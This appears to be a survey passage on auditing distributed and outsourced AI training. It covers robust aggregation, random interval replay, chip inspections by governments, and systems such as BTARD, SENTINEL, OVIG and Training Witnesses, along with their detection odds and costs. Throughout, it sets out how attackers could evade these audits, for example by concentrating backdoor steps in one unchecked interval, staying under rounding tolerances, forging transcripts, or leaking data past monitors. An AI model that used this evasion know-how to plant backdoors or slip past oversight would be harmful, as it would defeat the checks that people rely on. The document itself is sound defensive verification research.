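Even an auditor who sees every update cannot tell whether the workers computed them honestly. Wu and Shi (2026), in *Heterogeneity-calibrated Byzantine-robust distributed composite quantile regression*, prove this with a small example. Three workers send a server the numbers $-a$, $0$ and $a$, and exactly one worker is known to be Byzantine. The honest average is $-a/2$ if the third worker is Byzantine and $a/2$ if the first is. The server receives the same numbers from the same workers in both cases, so any fixed rule for estimating the honest average is wrong by at least $a/2$ in one of them.

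The honest workers report exact values, so random noise does not contribute to this error. With $m$ workers, $b$ of them Byzantine, the same construction gives an error of at least $a/(m-b)$. More workers reduce the error for a given $a$, but $a$ can be as large as the attacker likes. This is why Allouah and colleagues hold that no meaningful guarantee is possible without a limit on how much honest workers' data differ.

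In a training run, the worker that sends $a$ might be a hospital with unusual patients or a careful attacker. Watching it for longer does not show which, because an attacker can invent a dataset, train on it faithfully, and send the same updates as an honest worker who holds such data.

An attacker does not need to send unusual updates. In an experiment by Karimireddy and colleagues, five of 25 workers copied one honest worker while training a digit recogniser on uneven data, so every update was one that an honest worker had computed. Accuracy was 93% with a plain mean, 64% with the median and 37% with Krum. Identical updates would show that someone was copying, but not who, and a little added noise would hide the copying.

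The trimmed mean can also return a value that comes entirely from an attacker. If two honest workers send 0.8 and 1.2 and a Byzantine worker sends 0.9, a server that trims the lowest and highest values discards both honest ones and returns 0.9. The result is only 0.1 from the honest average of 1.0, and no Byzantine value could have moved it more than 0.2 from that average. Wu and Shi point out that such a report may be harmless or even helpful in one round, but that the server cannot distinguish it from one chosen to bias a later round.

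A robust aggregator gives an estimate with bounded error, but it does not prove that the workers were honest. This holds even in the most favourable case that Karimireddy and colleagues analyse, where the model is large enough to fit all honest workers' data at once. The honest gradients then all approach zero at the same point, and training can still reach the optimum if there are few enough attackers. But a worker that sends tiny made-up updates near the end of such a run would look just like an honest one.

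### Why a good benchmark score does not settle it

Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested in *OVIG* whether ordinary benchmarks reveal tampering. They trained an image classifier and a four-billion-parameter language model for 10,000 steps each. The attacker chose ten target examples per model and manipulated the gradients in 100 steps for each example to make the model give a chosen wrong answer. All ten attacks succeeded on both models. The image classifier's accuracy fell from 93.14% to 93.06%, and the language model's accuracy at predicting the next token rose by 0.02 points.

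Benchmarks miss such attacks because they average over many inputs. On a test with 10,000 images, ten changed answers alter the accuracy by at most 0.1 percentage points, which is less than the sampling error of about 0.25 points at 93% accuracy.

### The odds that an audit finds tampering

An audit checks the procedure itself. The operator divides the run into intervals and saves the state of the model at each boundary, and the auditor reruns a random selection of the intervals. If $B$ of $N$ intervals are bad and the auditor checks $q$ of them, the hypergeometric formula gives the chance of finding at least one:

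$$1 - \frac{\binom{N-B}{q}}{\binom{N}{q}}.$$

The table applies the formula to 1,000 intervals, of which the auditor checks 100.

| Bad intervals | Chance that the audit finds at least one |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10% |
| 5 | 41% |
| 10 | 65% |
| 20 | 88% |
| 44 | 99% |

These figures assume that the auditor recognises every bad interval it reruns. If half of those intervals pass the comparison, the chance of catching an attacker with ten bad intervals falls from 65% to about 40%.

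Random audits are good at finding widespread cheating, such as an operator skipping a tenth of the work to save money, but poor at finding rare tampering. An attacker who needs 100 manipulated steps can put them all in one interval, and an audit of 10% of the intervals will miss them nine times out of ten.

A 10% chance of detection can still deter cheating if the penalty is more than nine times the gain. Su and colleagues therefore require whoever runs the training to put down a deposit and forfeit it if an interval fails the check. This should deter a company that wants to save computing costs, but it will not deter an attacker who values a backdoor more than any deposit.

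An audit that finds nothing is also informative. In a long run where a fraction $p$ of the intervals is bad, $q$ random checks all come back clean with probability $(1-p)^q$. Setting this to 5% gives the largest fraction that the audit cannot rule out at 95% confidence, which is roughly $3/q$. Cankaya (2026), in *A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification*, a working paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives these values:

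| Checks, all clean | Largest bad fraction at 95% confidence |
|---|---|
| 100 | 2.95% |
| 300 | 0.99% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% |
| 3,000 | 0.10% |
| 10,000 | 0.03% |

The confidence level describes the method, not the particular run. If more than 2.95% of a run's intervals were bad, fewer than one audit in twenty would find no bad intervals. For a run with 1,000 intervals, the exact formula gives a slightly tighter bound of at most 28 bad intervals after 100 clean checks, at the same confidence level.

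The size of the run does not appear in the second table, so a larger run needs no more checks to establish the same fraction. Cankaya considers this the main attraction of random sampling. However, a small fraction of a large run can still be many updates. Google's Japanese keyboard model used 19.5 million updates. If an auditor could check 3,000 of them and found nothing wrong, up to about 19,500 could still be bad.

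### What a valid audit requires

All of these calculations fail if the operator can influence which records the auditor checks, or can change the records after learning which ones the auditor picked.

The operator must therefore commit to its records before the draw. In the system by Su and colleagues, it publishes a cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint that stops matching if anyone alters a saved state. Each interval must start from the exact state where the previous one ended. The first state must match the declared starting model, and the last must match the model the customer receives. Without these links, an operator could submit the records of a faithful run and deliver a different model.

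Verification must also prevent the operator from freely choosing the starting point and data order. Otherwise, an operator could declare the finished model to be the starting point and claim that no training was necessary, or construct examples whose gradients lead to the model it wants. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses this by deriving the random seed from a hash of the training data. The seed determines both the initial parameters and the order of the examples, so changing a single example changes both.

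The selection of intervals to check must be unpredictable. If it depended only on the operator's own records, the operator could change a trivial detail and recompute the selection until it missed every bad interval. With ten bad intervals among 1,000 and 100 checks, this would take about three attempts on average. Su and colleagues prevent this by mixing in a random number that becomes public only after the operator has committed.

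The auditor also needs the data. *Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (2021) assumes public datasets, so any participant can recompute another's gradient. An auditor cannot do this when the data are private, as in federated learning on phones. Su and colleagues offer no privacy for the data during an audit, and Choi and colleagues assume a trusted auditor who may see the data, the model and the code.

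An auditor has to count a missing record as a failed check. Suppose 10% of the workers have gone offline permanently, their data can't be recovered, and the auditor excuses their missing records. Then up to a tenth of the updates may be bad, even if all the others pass. Missing records are routine under partial participation, which makes runs on volunteers' devices particularly hard to audit.

Finally, the auditor must allow for small numerical differences. Computers round the results of additions, and different chips add the same numbers in different orders, so two honest runs rarely agree exactly. Choi and colleagues use a test from earlier work that compares the discrepancy with the distance the model moved. If $W_{i-1}$ and $W_i$ are the saved states around an interval and $\hat W_i$ is the auditor's result, the interval passes if

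$$\frac{\|\hat W_i - W_i\|}{\tfrac12\big(\|\hat W_i - W_{i-1}\| + \|W_i - W_{i-1}\|\big)} < \epsilon.$$

Su and colleagues instead compute gradients at the saved state and at the auditor's own result, and compare the difference with the differences they measured between honest runs on different chips.

With either test, an attacker could alter every interval by slightly less than the tolerance, and no number of checks would detect it. A stricter tolerance causes false alarms. If the test wrongly rejects one honest interval in a thousand, 100 checks will raise an alarm in about 10% of honest runs. Cankaya adds that a mismatch alone doesn't show whether the cause was cheating, a software error or a bit flipped by a cosmic ray. The parties therefore have to agree in advance on how to investigate a mismatch.

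### What aggregation and audits achieve together

Aggregation and audits make up for each other's main weakness. An audit limits how many rounds can be bad but may miss a severe one. Aggregation limits how far that round can move the model, but without an audit, attackers can push in every round.

Let $c$ be the most that false updates can change the aggregate in one round, and $e$ the largest change that fits within the audit's tolerance. With step size $\gamma$ and $B$ bad rounds out of $T$, tampering adds at most

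$$\gamma\big(Bc + (T-B)\,e\big)$$

to the model. After $q$ clean checks, $B$ is at most about $3T/q$ with 95% confidence, so the bound becomes roughly $\gamma T(3c/q + e)$.

Suppose the five workers from the first example train for 1,000 rounds with a step size of 0.01, and the four honest workers send the same values every round. A faithful run moves the parameter by about 10. The fifth worker can only move the trimmed mean within the range 0.93 to 1.07, so $c$ is 0.13. The auditor recomputes all the updates in 100 random rounds, and the tolerance is small enough to ignore.

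| Protection | Largest shift that tampering can cause |
|---|---|
| Plain mean, no audit | Unlimited |
| Plain mean, clean audit | Unlimited, since a single bad round escapes with 90% probability |
| Trimmed mean, no audit | 1.33 |
| Trimmed mean, clean audit | 0.04, with 95% confidence |

The last figure depends on both protections working. If a round has more Byzantine reports than the trim count, $c$ has no limit, and the audit will probably miss that one round. Capping the length of each step, as in the clipping methods described earlier, would restore a limit. The auditor must also confirm, in each round it checks, that the server applied the trimmed mean.

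The bound covers only the shift that tampering adds directly, which later training can shrink or enlarge. On a convex loss, ordinary gradient steps of suitable size never move two copies of a model further apart, so the shifts at most add up. This is not guaranteed for neural networks. A small change to the right parameters may also be enough to create a backdoor, so limiting how far the parameters move does not limit how much the model's behaviour changes.

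*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* combines the two protections during training. Participants aggregate their gradients with a method that tolerates Byzantine workers, and after each step they jointly draw random validators, each of whom checks one other participant. A separate procedure deals with validators who make false accusations. Suppose honest validators check five of 100 participants after each step. A participant who cheats in every step then lasts 20 steps on average and has a 95% chance of being caught within 59. If the others expel cheaters, the total harm from each one is limited to what the aggregator lets through in that time, but an attacker who can return under a new name gets another 20 steps on average.

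### Inspectors from outside

Governments may want to check training runs they take no part in, including those of rival states. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes random chip inspections for this. Each AI chip would save a hash of the part of the model in its memory at random moments. Inspectors would choose chips from a registry of all owners and read the hashes. For each hash, the owner would have to provide a *training transcript* that explains it, consisting of the run's data, settings and saved states.

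Inspectors aim to catch large training runs that break an agreed rule. If each chip records one hash every ten days on average, 95% of the chips in such a run hold evidence after a month. To catch the run with 90% probability, the inspectors need a sample that contains about 2.3 incriminating chips on average. Shavit's formula then gives roughly 2.4 inspections a year for every run of that size that the owner's chips could complete in a year.

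For example, 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips could complete about 317 runs of $10^{25}$ operations in a year, so inspectors would have to check 771 chips annually. For a run the size of GPT-3, which is about 30 times smaller, they would have to check 24,300. Shavit also considers a world with ten million chips, each three times as fast as an H100. Catching a run of $10^{25}$ operations anywhere in that world would take 232,000 inspections a year. If each inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that is 232 inspectors, fewer than the 280 that the International Atomic Energy Agency had in 2021. The number of inspectors needed grows in proportion to the world's computing power.

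A clean result would show, with the chosen confidence, that nobody used the registered and monitored chips for a large forbidden run. The guarantee covers only runs of at least twice the threshold, because a hash saved before a run passes the threshold proves nothing. It also excludes runs on consumer graphics cards and on older chips without the necessary security features. Some chips would be exempt because their owners use them for other work, such as climate modelling. Several owners could also each contribute a few chips to a shared run, so Shavit suggests sampling all owners together as if they were one.

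A forged transcript is a harder problem. An owner might use more compute than the original run did to construct a false history that ends in the right hash, and Shavit leaves open how to detect this reliably. Choi and colleagues provide a partial answer. Models briefly fit their most recent training examples unusually well, so an auditor can test whether each saved state shows this effect for the data the owner declared. The test takes little enough compute to run on every interval instead of a sample.

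However, the method of Choi and colleagues cannot search for undeclared data. They accept that any efficient check will almost certainly miss changes to a few examples, which may be enough to create a backdoor. Their method can also miss small direct edits to the parameters. It does not apply to reinforcement learning, where the model's own behaviour generates the data, so nobody can fix the data in advance.

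Cankaya's 2026 proposal assumes even less trust, since it involves two rival states that distrust each other's chips. Devices on a data centre's network cables would copy the traffic entering and leaving groups of AI servers, and send the other state only hashes of it. Months later, that state could pick some of the hashes at random. The operator would then have to supply the matching data to separate computers in a sealed room inside its own facility. Each computer would be trusted by a different party, and each would repeat the computation. They would release a verdict only if they agreed, and the data would never leave the building.

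In theory, the design thus meets the requirement for data without the operator having to hand them over. It also reduces the need for a numerical tolerance, because the operator records the details that determine how the chips round their results, such as how many requests they processed together. Cankaya argues that the computation can then be repeated exactly, even on different hardware.

If the monitoring works, clean checks would show that the declared computations explain all but a small fraction of the recorded traffic. An undeclared data centre would have no monitoring devices. A cheater could also try to get information past the devices by radio or through the power lines. Cankaya aims to keep such leaks below a few kilobits per second, because stopping them entirely is much harder. Training is harder to monitor than everyday use of a finished model because the chips exchange far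 more data. The monitored group may have to include the whole cluster, or the devices may have to sample the cluster's much faster internal network.

The proposal is a working draft, and some of its components don't exist yet. Cankaya leaves some questions open, including whether such checks could deter someone from planting a backdoor during training.

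## Tests of audits that recompute part of the training

Researchers have built several smaller audit systems and tried to defeat them in experiments. Some check a random part of the work during training, so the other participants can remove a cheater early. Others check the work after training ends, when the customer can respond to a failed check only by rejecting the model.

### Random validators in BTARD

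*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* calls its protocol BTARD. It has no server, and all $n$ workers hold the same public dataset. One step runs as follows:

1. A public random seed determines each worker's training examples. The worker computes a gradient on them, cuts it into $n$ pieces and publishes a hash of each piece.
2. Worker $j$ collects everyone's $j$-th piece, combines the pieces by centered clipping, publishes a hash of the result and sends the result to the others.
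3. The workers jointly draw a random number that no attacker can predict or steer. They use it to test whether each worker combined its pieces correctly.
4. The same draw picks $m$ validators and assigns each a worker to check. A validator recomputes that worker's gradient instead of computing its own next one.
5. A validator who finds a mismatch accuses the worker. Everyone else then recomputes the gradient, compares it with the published hashes and bans whichever of the two was wrong.

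The hashes force attackers to commit to their gradients before they know whom the validators will check. The test in the third step uses a property of centered clipping. If $x$ is the correct result for the pieces $g_1, \dots, g_n$ and $\tau$ is the clipping radius, the shortened deviations cancel out:

$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} (g_i - x)\min\left\{1, \frac{\tau}{\|g_i - x\|}\right\} = 0.$$

For each piece, every worker publishes a single number, the component of its deviation along a random direction. If the numbers for a piece do not add up to zero, someone has cheated. The amount of extra communication grows with the square of the number of workers but not with the size of the model.

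The number of validators also appears in the convergence bound. For non-convex losses, the number of steps needed to bring the expected squared gradient down to $\varepsilon^2$ is of order

$$\frac{\Delta_0 L}{\varepsilon^2} + \frac{\sigma^2}{n}\cdot\frac{\Delta_0 L}{\varepsilon^4} + \frac{n^2\delta}{m}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{\varepsilon^2},$$

where $\delta$ is the Byzantine share and $\Delta_0$ again bounds the gap between the initial and the lowest loss. The first two terms also apply to ordinary parallel training without attackers. The third is the cost of the attackers, and doubling the number of validators halves it. A worker that cheats in every step lasts for roughly $n/m$ steps before a validator checks it, and clipping limits the harm it can do in each of them.

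As $\varepsilon$ shrinks, the second term outgrows the third, so attackers add almost nothing to the time needed for high accuracy. With worker momentum, the attackers' term grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$ and never becomes negligible. BTARD has this advantage because it bans attackers, so they can't attack for the whole run.

The factor $n^2$ is a drawback because it makes the third term grow with the size of the group, even if one worker in 16 is always a validator. The factor $n^2\delta/m$ is 112 for 16 workers with seven Byzantine and one validator, and 496 for 64 workers with 31 Byzantine and four validators. The $n^2$ would fall to $n$ if everyone knew how many attackers were active in each step, but that is unrealistic.

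### How quickly BTARD removed attackers

The main test trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with 16 workers, seven of them Byzantine. The seven behaved honestly for 1,000 steps and then attacked in every step until the others banned them. When one of them was randomly chosen as a validator, it never accused anyone.

With strong clipping and one validator per step, the model recovered from every attack except ALIE, which required two validators, or an eighth of the 16 workers' computing power. The median, the geometric median and centered clipping without checks failed against most of the attacks. When nobody attacked, BTARD changed the final accuracy by between −0.6% and +0.1%.

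The honest workers usually removed all seven attackers within 150 of the 25,000 steps. This is plausible, since removing all seven by random draws should take 37 steps on average. An honest validator checks an attacker in about 26% of steps at first ($9/16 \times 7/15$) and in 10% once only one attacker is left. Attackers who cheated only in every tenth step lasted about ten times as long but did less damage at the peak, and one validator was enough to stop them.

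The researchers also trained ALBERT-large, a language model, on 16 machines with seven attackers and one validator. Some attacks raised the loss considerably, but the model recovered in much less time than it would have taken to reach the same point from scratch. They left out ALIE, the only attack that had required a second validator, because it was hard to run efficiently on separate machines.

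In a larger test with 31 attackers among 64 machines and four validators, the honest machines banned all attackers within 100 to 150 steps. With uniform draws, detection should have taken about 51 steps on average, so it was slower than expected. The test covered two attacks, with one run each.

BTARD is poorly suited to partial participation. A worker that misses a deadline has violated the protocol, and any other worker can have it removed but must leave too. The proof assumes that every such pair includes at least one Byzantine worker, but an honest worker may lose its connection. If one of the nine honest workers in the first test lost its connection and another honest worker reported it, seven honest and seven Byzantine workers would remain, so honest workers would no longer be a majority.

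A further difficulty is that honest machines with different types of chip rarely produce the same hash, because their gradients must agree to the last bit. The 16 machines in the ALBERT test all had the same type of chip.

An extension lets newcomers join during training, but the model does not use a newcomer's gradients until validators have approved $T$ of them. If an attacker with one graphics card splits its time evenly between two identities and $T = 10$, each identity has only a 1 in 1,024 chance of passing, so the attacker does better by running one identity honestly. The researchers present the extension as a heuristic, without a convergence proof. Under it, a trusted worker loses its place if a single record is missing.

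### Secure hardware and small steps

Random checks will probably miss an attack that takes only one step, so an audit also needs a limit on how far one step can move the model.

*GINN* (Asvadishirehjini, Kantarcioglu and Malin, 2022) combines random checks with narrow gradient clipping for customers who train models on rented cloud computers. It relies on a *trusted execution environment*, a secure area of the main processor whose contents even the machine's owner cannot alter undetected. Because secure processors are slow, an ordinary graphics chip computes the gradients. The secure area chooses the examples and random seeds, clips each gradient to a narrow range, updates the model and saves an authenticated snapshot. It recomputes a random selection of steps in the background and signs the final model only if it finds no violation.

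If the processor checks each step with probability $p$, it misses all $M$ bad steps with probability $(1-p)^M$. Asvadishirehjini and colleagues aim for a 99.9% detection rate, which requires an attack to include at least 688 bad steps if the processor checks 1% of steps, or 66 if it checks 10%. Clipping has to be tight enough that the attacker needs that many bad steps, though theory suggests that very tight clipping can slow training.

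In experiments with known backdoor attacks, this system was 2 to 20 times faster than doing all the work in secure hardware. The detection rate depends on how many steps those attacks took, so an attack that needed fewer steps would be detected less often.

*Towards TEE-Certified DP* (Ge, Qu and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar design against a different kind of cheating. A company may promise *differential privacy*, which means adding random noise to every update so that the model reveals little about any one person. The noise makes the model less accurate, so the company has a reason to leave it out. To prevent this, the secure processor adds the noise itself and recomputes randomly chosen gradients. This made training language models 4.4% to 14.9% slower, whereas training entirely in the secure processor took eight to nine times as long.

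The audit is designed to tolerate fewer than 50 bad steps, which is less than 1% of each language-model run. A 99% chance of catching at least one of 50 bad steps requires checking about 8.8% of all steps. In the tests, 50 bad steps improved the model by less than one point on every task except one, where the gain was 2.3 points. Standard attempts to guess whether a person's record was in the training data worked no better on these models than on honestly trained private models.

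These results apply to a company that wants a more accurate model. They do not cover an insider who wants to expose a particular person. For that worst case, Ge and colleagues derive that $M$ bad steps out of $T$, on a dataset of $N$ records, multiply the privacy loss by about

$$\sqrt{1 + \frac{M}{T}\left(4N^2 - 1\right)}.$$

They say the factor can reach hundreds. For 50,000 records and 50 bad steps out of 5,000, the formula gives 10,000, which would make the promise of privacy worthless. So the tolerance is reasonable given a company's usual incentives, but not as a guarantee to the people in the dataset.

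Unlike other audits, the system also limits attackers who stay just within the tolerance for rounding differences at every step. Ge and colleagues have the secure processor add up the discrepancies it finds and stop the run when the total exceeds a fixed limit. If a discrepancy is unusually large, the processor repeats the calculation at higher precision before acting on it. Honest runs reach only a small fraction of the limit, but an attacker who stays close to the tolerance soon exceeds it.

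### Monitoring every message in a split model

Random checks may come too late if a few bad steps can ruin a run. Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues at Pluralis, the company behind the open Pluralis-8B run described earlier, raise this objection in *SENTINEL* (2026) for models split across workers. Several workers share each stage of such a model, passing intermediate results to the next stage and gradients back to the previous one. One bad intermediate result can cause honest workers in later stages to compute wrong gradients.

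The SENTINEL system places a trusted verifier between each pair of stages. The verifier keeps a running average of what the workers in a stage have sent and measures, in four ways, how far each new message is from that average, without recomputing anything. The system removes a worker after five violations, or immediately if its deviation is 100 times the threshold. When a verifier flags a message, the verifiers at later stages stop judging that batch, so honest workers aren't blamed for bad inputs.

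SENTINEL examines every message but checks only whether it looks normal. Like a robust aggregator, it therefore accepts an invented message that resembles honest ones.

The main test trained a language model with 0.6 billion parameters on 128 workers, a quarter of them malicious. Without an attack, the final loss was 3.82. Attacks on the intermediate results raised it to between 3.89 and 11.76 without verification, but with SENTINEL it stayed between 3.81 and 3.84. In most of these cases, the verifiers removed an attacker within seven steps on average.

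Workers that reversed their gradients or randomly changed some of the signs never triggered an alarm, and the final loss was between 3.89 and 3.99. Dolatabadi and colleagues argue that undetected attacks do little harm, and prove that the resulting error is at most proportional to the detection threshold. But at a loss of 3.99 instead of 3.82, the model gives the correct next word a probability about 16% lower on average. The tests also covered only disruption of training, so a backdoor that leaves the loss unchanged could go unnoticed.

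Results for larger models were less consistent. With four billion parameters and 176 workers, SENTINEL caught 69% of the attackers, and the loss was 3.71 instead of 3.67. In one test with 1.2 billion parameters, it caught every attacker, but more than 60% of the workers it flagged were honest.

The method also requires the verifiers and the workers that run the first and last layers to be honest. Only honest workers may take part in a warm-up phase, which lasted 1,000 of the 5,000 steps in the main test. Fewer than half of the workers in each stage may be malicious.

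The last condition brings back the problem of corrupt majorities in small groups. In the main test, each stage had eight workers, exactly two of them malicious. If the organisers had instead assigned workers to stages at random, there would have been a roughly 80% chance of at least one stage having four or more attackers. Dolatabadi and colleagues give a formula for the number of attackers that random assignment can tolerate. For 16 stages of eight workers and a 1% risk of failure, the formula gives a negative number, so it provides no guarantee. With 100 workers per stage, it allows about 31% of them to be malicious.

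### When small steps make random checks fast enough

The BTARD tests are some evidence against the objection that random checks come too late. The attackers had up to 150 steps to attack, and in some tests they multiplied their gradients by 1,000, but the model recovered because clipping limited the damage.

Limiting the size of each training step helps if an attack then needs many more steps than the attacker can expect to take before being caught. An auditor has a 99% chance of catching an attack after about 460 bad steps if it checks 1% of steps, or after 44 if it checks 10%. If an attack can damage the model in fewer steps, the auditor needs to check more often or set a tighter limit. When a model is split into stages, the auditor also has to work out which stage introduced an error.

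Backdoors are harder to detect because they may need few manipulated steps. In the tests by Su and colleagues described in the previous section, 100 such steps were enough to change the model's answer to a chosen example. Checking 1% of steps at random would miss an attack of that length 37% of the time. Statistical monitoring might not do better, since the manipulated gradients may look normal. A system could reasonably use monitoring to stop conspicuous attacks within a few steps and recomputation to find some of the inconspicuous ones.

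### Replaying intervals after the run

In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) introduced the basic method for checking a training run afterwards. A verifier recomputes some of the intervals between the trainer's saved states and compares the resulting parameters with the saved ones. The researchers wanted to settle disputes about who had trained a model and to check untrusted workers in distributed training.

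Rounding differences between chips accumulate during an interval, so longer intervals require a larger tolerance, which attackers can exploit. The OVIG system by Su and colleagues compares gradients instead of parameters. It is for customers who pay a provider to adapt an existing model to their data.

After the provider has committed to its saved states, each member of a committee replays the randomly chosen intervals of training. The member then compares the gradient at its own end state with the gradient at the provider's end state, element by element, and summarises the differences by their percentiles.

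The permitted differences come from honest runs on ten types of chip, done before the job starts. An interval passes only if every percentile is at most three times the largest value from those runs. Su and colleagues prefer percentiles to a single distance because a distance can hide a large change in a few parameters.

The check rarely rejects an honest step. Without the threefold margin, the limits rejected at most 0.43% of honest steps. With the margin, the highest rate was 1.1%, when the limits came from a different dataset. At that rate, an audit of 25 intervals would reject 24% of honest runs, and a provider loses its payment and part of its deposit if a single interval fails. It therefore seems wise to recalibrate for each new dataset.

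In the intervals it examined, the check found every shortcut the researchers tried, such as skipping a tenth of the examples or computing at lower precision. They also simulated a provider that knew the limits and pushed the model towards chosen wrong answers as hard as the limits allowed. The provider failed for all 100 target examples on each of three models. Without a check, it succeeded in 86% to 100% of cases. When the check instead compared parameters over intervals of 2,000 steps, the provider succeeded in 11% to 100% of cases, depending on the model.

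Comparing gradients is a clear improvement, at least for these models. But the success rate of zero applies only to intervals that the committee replays, and an attacker who needs to corrupt only one interval will usually go undetected.

### What OVIG costs and whom it relies on

The estimate is for a run of one million steps with a saved state every 2,000 steps. If a five-member committee replays 25 of the 500 intervals, the total computation rises by 14.3%. Replaying only five intervals reduces the increase to 3.1%, but the provider must then deposit about $2,436 instead of $493, because the committee is less likely to catch cheating. Saving every step and checking 5% of them would multiply the total computation by 16.5, mainly because the committee would have to load and authenticate so many saved states.

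Longer intervals also save storage. Saving the state every 2,000 steps cuts the provider's storage by a factor of 1,996, from 91 tebibytes to about 46 gibibytes. However, the training changed only 25 million of the model's four billion parameters. Saving all four billion at the same interval, at four bytes each, would take about 8 terabytes. Adam, a common training algorithm, stores two more numbers per parameter, which would bring the total to 24 terabytes.

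Su and colleagues note that OVIG detects only deviations that visibly change the gradients, and they exclude attacks on the training algorithm's own stored values. They also assume that the provider cares about money and that most committee members are honest. If a fifth of a large pool of potential members is dishonest, a random committee of five has a dishonest majority 5.8% of the time. A small reporting set can likewise have a dishonest majority by chance.

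### Exact replay

*Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (Srivastava, Arora and Boneh, 2024) removes the need for a tolerance. Suppose a calculation has to end in a whole number, and the trainer's chip gets 0.4999 before rounding while the auditor's gets 0.5001. The trainer rounds down to 0, the auditor rounds up to 1, and the two runs drift apart. If the trainer records that it rounded down, the auditor can do the same.

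The trainer and the auditor both compute at 64-bit precision and round to 32 bits after each layer of the network. The trainer logs the rounding direction when a value is so close to a rounding boundary that different chips could round it differently. In tests with an image classifier and GPT-2, a language model with 117 million parameters, three types of graphics chip produced identical models.

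The auditor reruns the entire training and compares hashes of its saved states with the trainer's. If the final hashes differ, the two parties find the first difference by repeatedly halving the part of the run that contains it. For a million saved states, this takes about 20 comparisons. A judge then only has to rerun the short stretch between the last matching state and the first differing one. A single honest auditor is enough, because its evidence does not depend on a majority vote.

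The method multiplied the trainer's time by 1.2 to 1.4 and the auditor's by 1.3 to 1.7. For GPT-2, the compressed logs took up about 20 megabytes per step, or 20 terabytes for a million steps. The auditor needed fewer than one in ten million of the logged decisions, but nobody yet knows how to predict which ones it will need. Su and colleagues estimate that exact replay needs about 1,149 times as much storage as OVIG and has 4.75 times its verification overhead.

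A dishonest trainer could still choose which way to round when two chips might disagree. Srivastava and colleagues think this gives an attacker little ability to manipulate the training, since such cases are rare and every possible result comes from the declared data and settings, but they leave the question open. They have not adapted the method to distributed training, where an auditor would also need to know which updates arrived in each round and in what order the server added them.

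### Checking steps on the trainer's own machine

In *Training Witnesses*, Liu and Sharma (2026) have the trainer's machine repeat a random 1% of steps during the run. This avoids differences between types of chip and the need to keep long series of saved states. The machine also produces a record that outsiders can check later on an ordinary processor.

The record contains a fingerprint of the model before and after every step, along with hashes of the training data. To compute the fingerprint, the program combines the parameters in fixed random ways and hashes the results. A change to only a few parameters will almost certainly alter the fingerprint. An attacker would have to change many at once to keep the fingerprint the same, which would make the change more likely to be found when the step is replayed. The program decides whether to replay a step only after it has recorded the result.

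For a model with two billion parameters on two GPUs, the system increased training time by at most 19% and memory use by at most 11%. It detected added, replaced or removed training data almost every time, at levels that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model. However, the tests spread the changes evenly over the run. A single bad step has a 99% chance of not being recomputed, so an attacker could reduce the chance of detection by concentrating the poisoned examples in a few steps.

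The main weakness is the program that creates the record, because it runs on a machine the trainer controls. Liu and Sharma disguise its code and assume that the trainer can neither alter it nor imitate its signatures. They replace this assumption with a cryptographic method in their formal proof, but chose the disguised program for speed. The assumption may be acceptable to a scientist who wants to show colleagues that a result is genuine, but probably not to a government that suspects a determined rival.

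### Comparing the systems

The overheads in the table are measured against different baselines, so they give only a rough idea of which system has lower overhead. In the tests of GINN, private training, OVIG, exact replay and Training Witnesses, one operator held all the records, so they do not show how well an audit works when some records are on the devices of workers who have left.

| System | What it checks | Who or what must be trustworthy | Reported cost | What can pass unseen |
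|---|---|---|---|---|
| BTARD | Gradients of randomly chosen workers in every step | Most of the workers | 1/16 to 1/8 of computing power | Cheating in a few steps, with limited effect |
| GINN | Random steps | The secure processor | 2 to 20 times faster than using only secure hardware | Attacks that need few steps |
| Private training, by Ge and colleagues | Random steps, and the length of every gradient | The secure processor | 4.4% to 14.9% more time for language models | A few dozen bad steps, and rounding-sized changes within a budget |
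| SENTINEL | Every message between stages, but only statistically | The verifiers, the workers in the warm-up and outer layers, and most workers in each stage | Light monitoring without recomputation | Anything that looks normal |
| OVIG | Random intervals | Most of the committee, and whoever sets the limits | 14.3% more computation when replaying 5% of intervals | Intervals outside the sample, and changes that gradients do not reveal |
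| Exact replay | The whole run | One auditor | 1.2 to 1.4 times the usual time for the trainer, 1.3 to 1.7 times for the auditor | A choice between nearly equal roundings |
| Training Witnesses | 1% of steps, and a fingerprint of every step | A program on the trainer's machine | Up to 19% more time | Cheating in a few steps |
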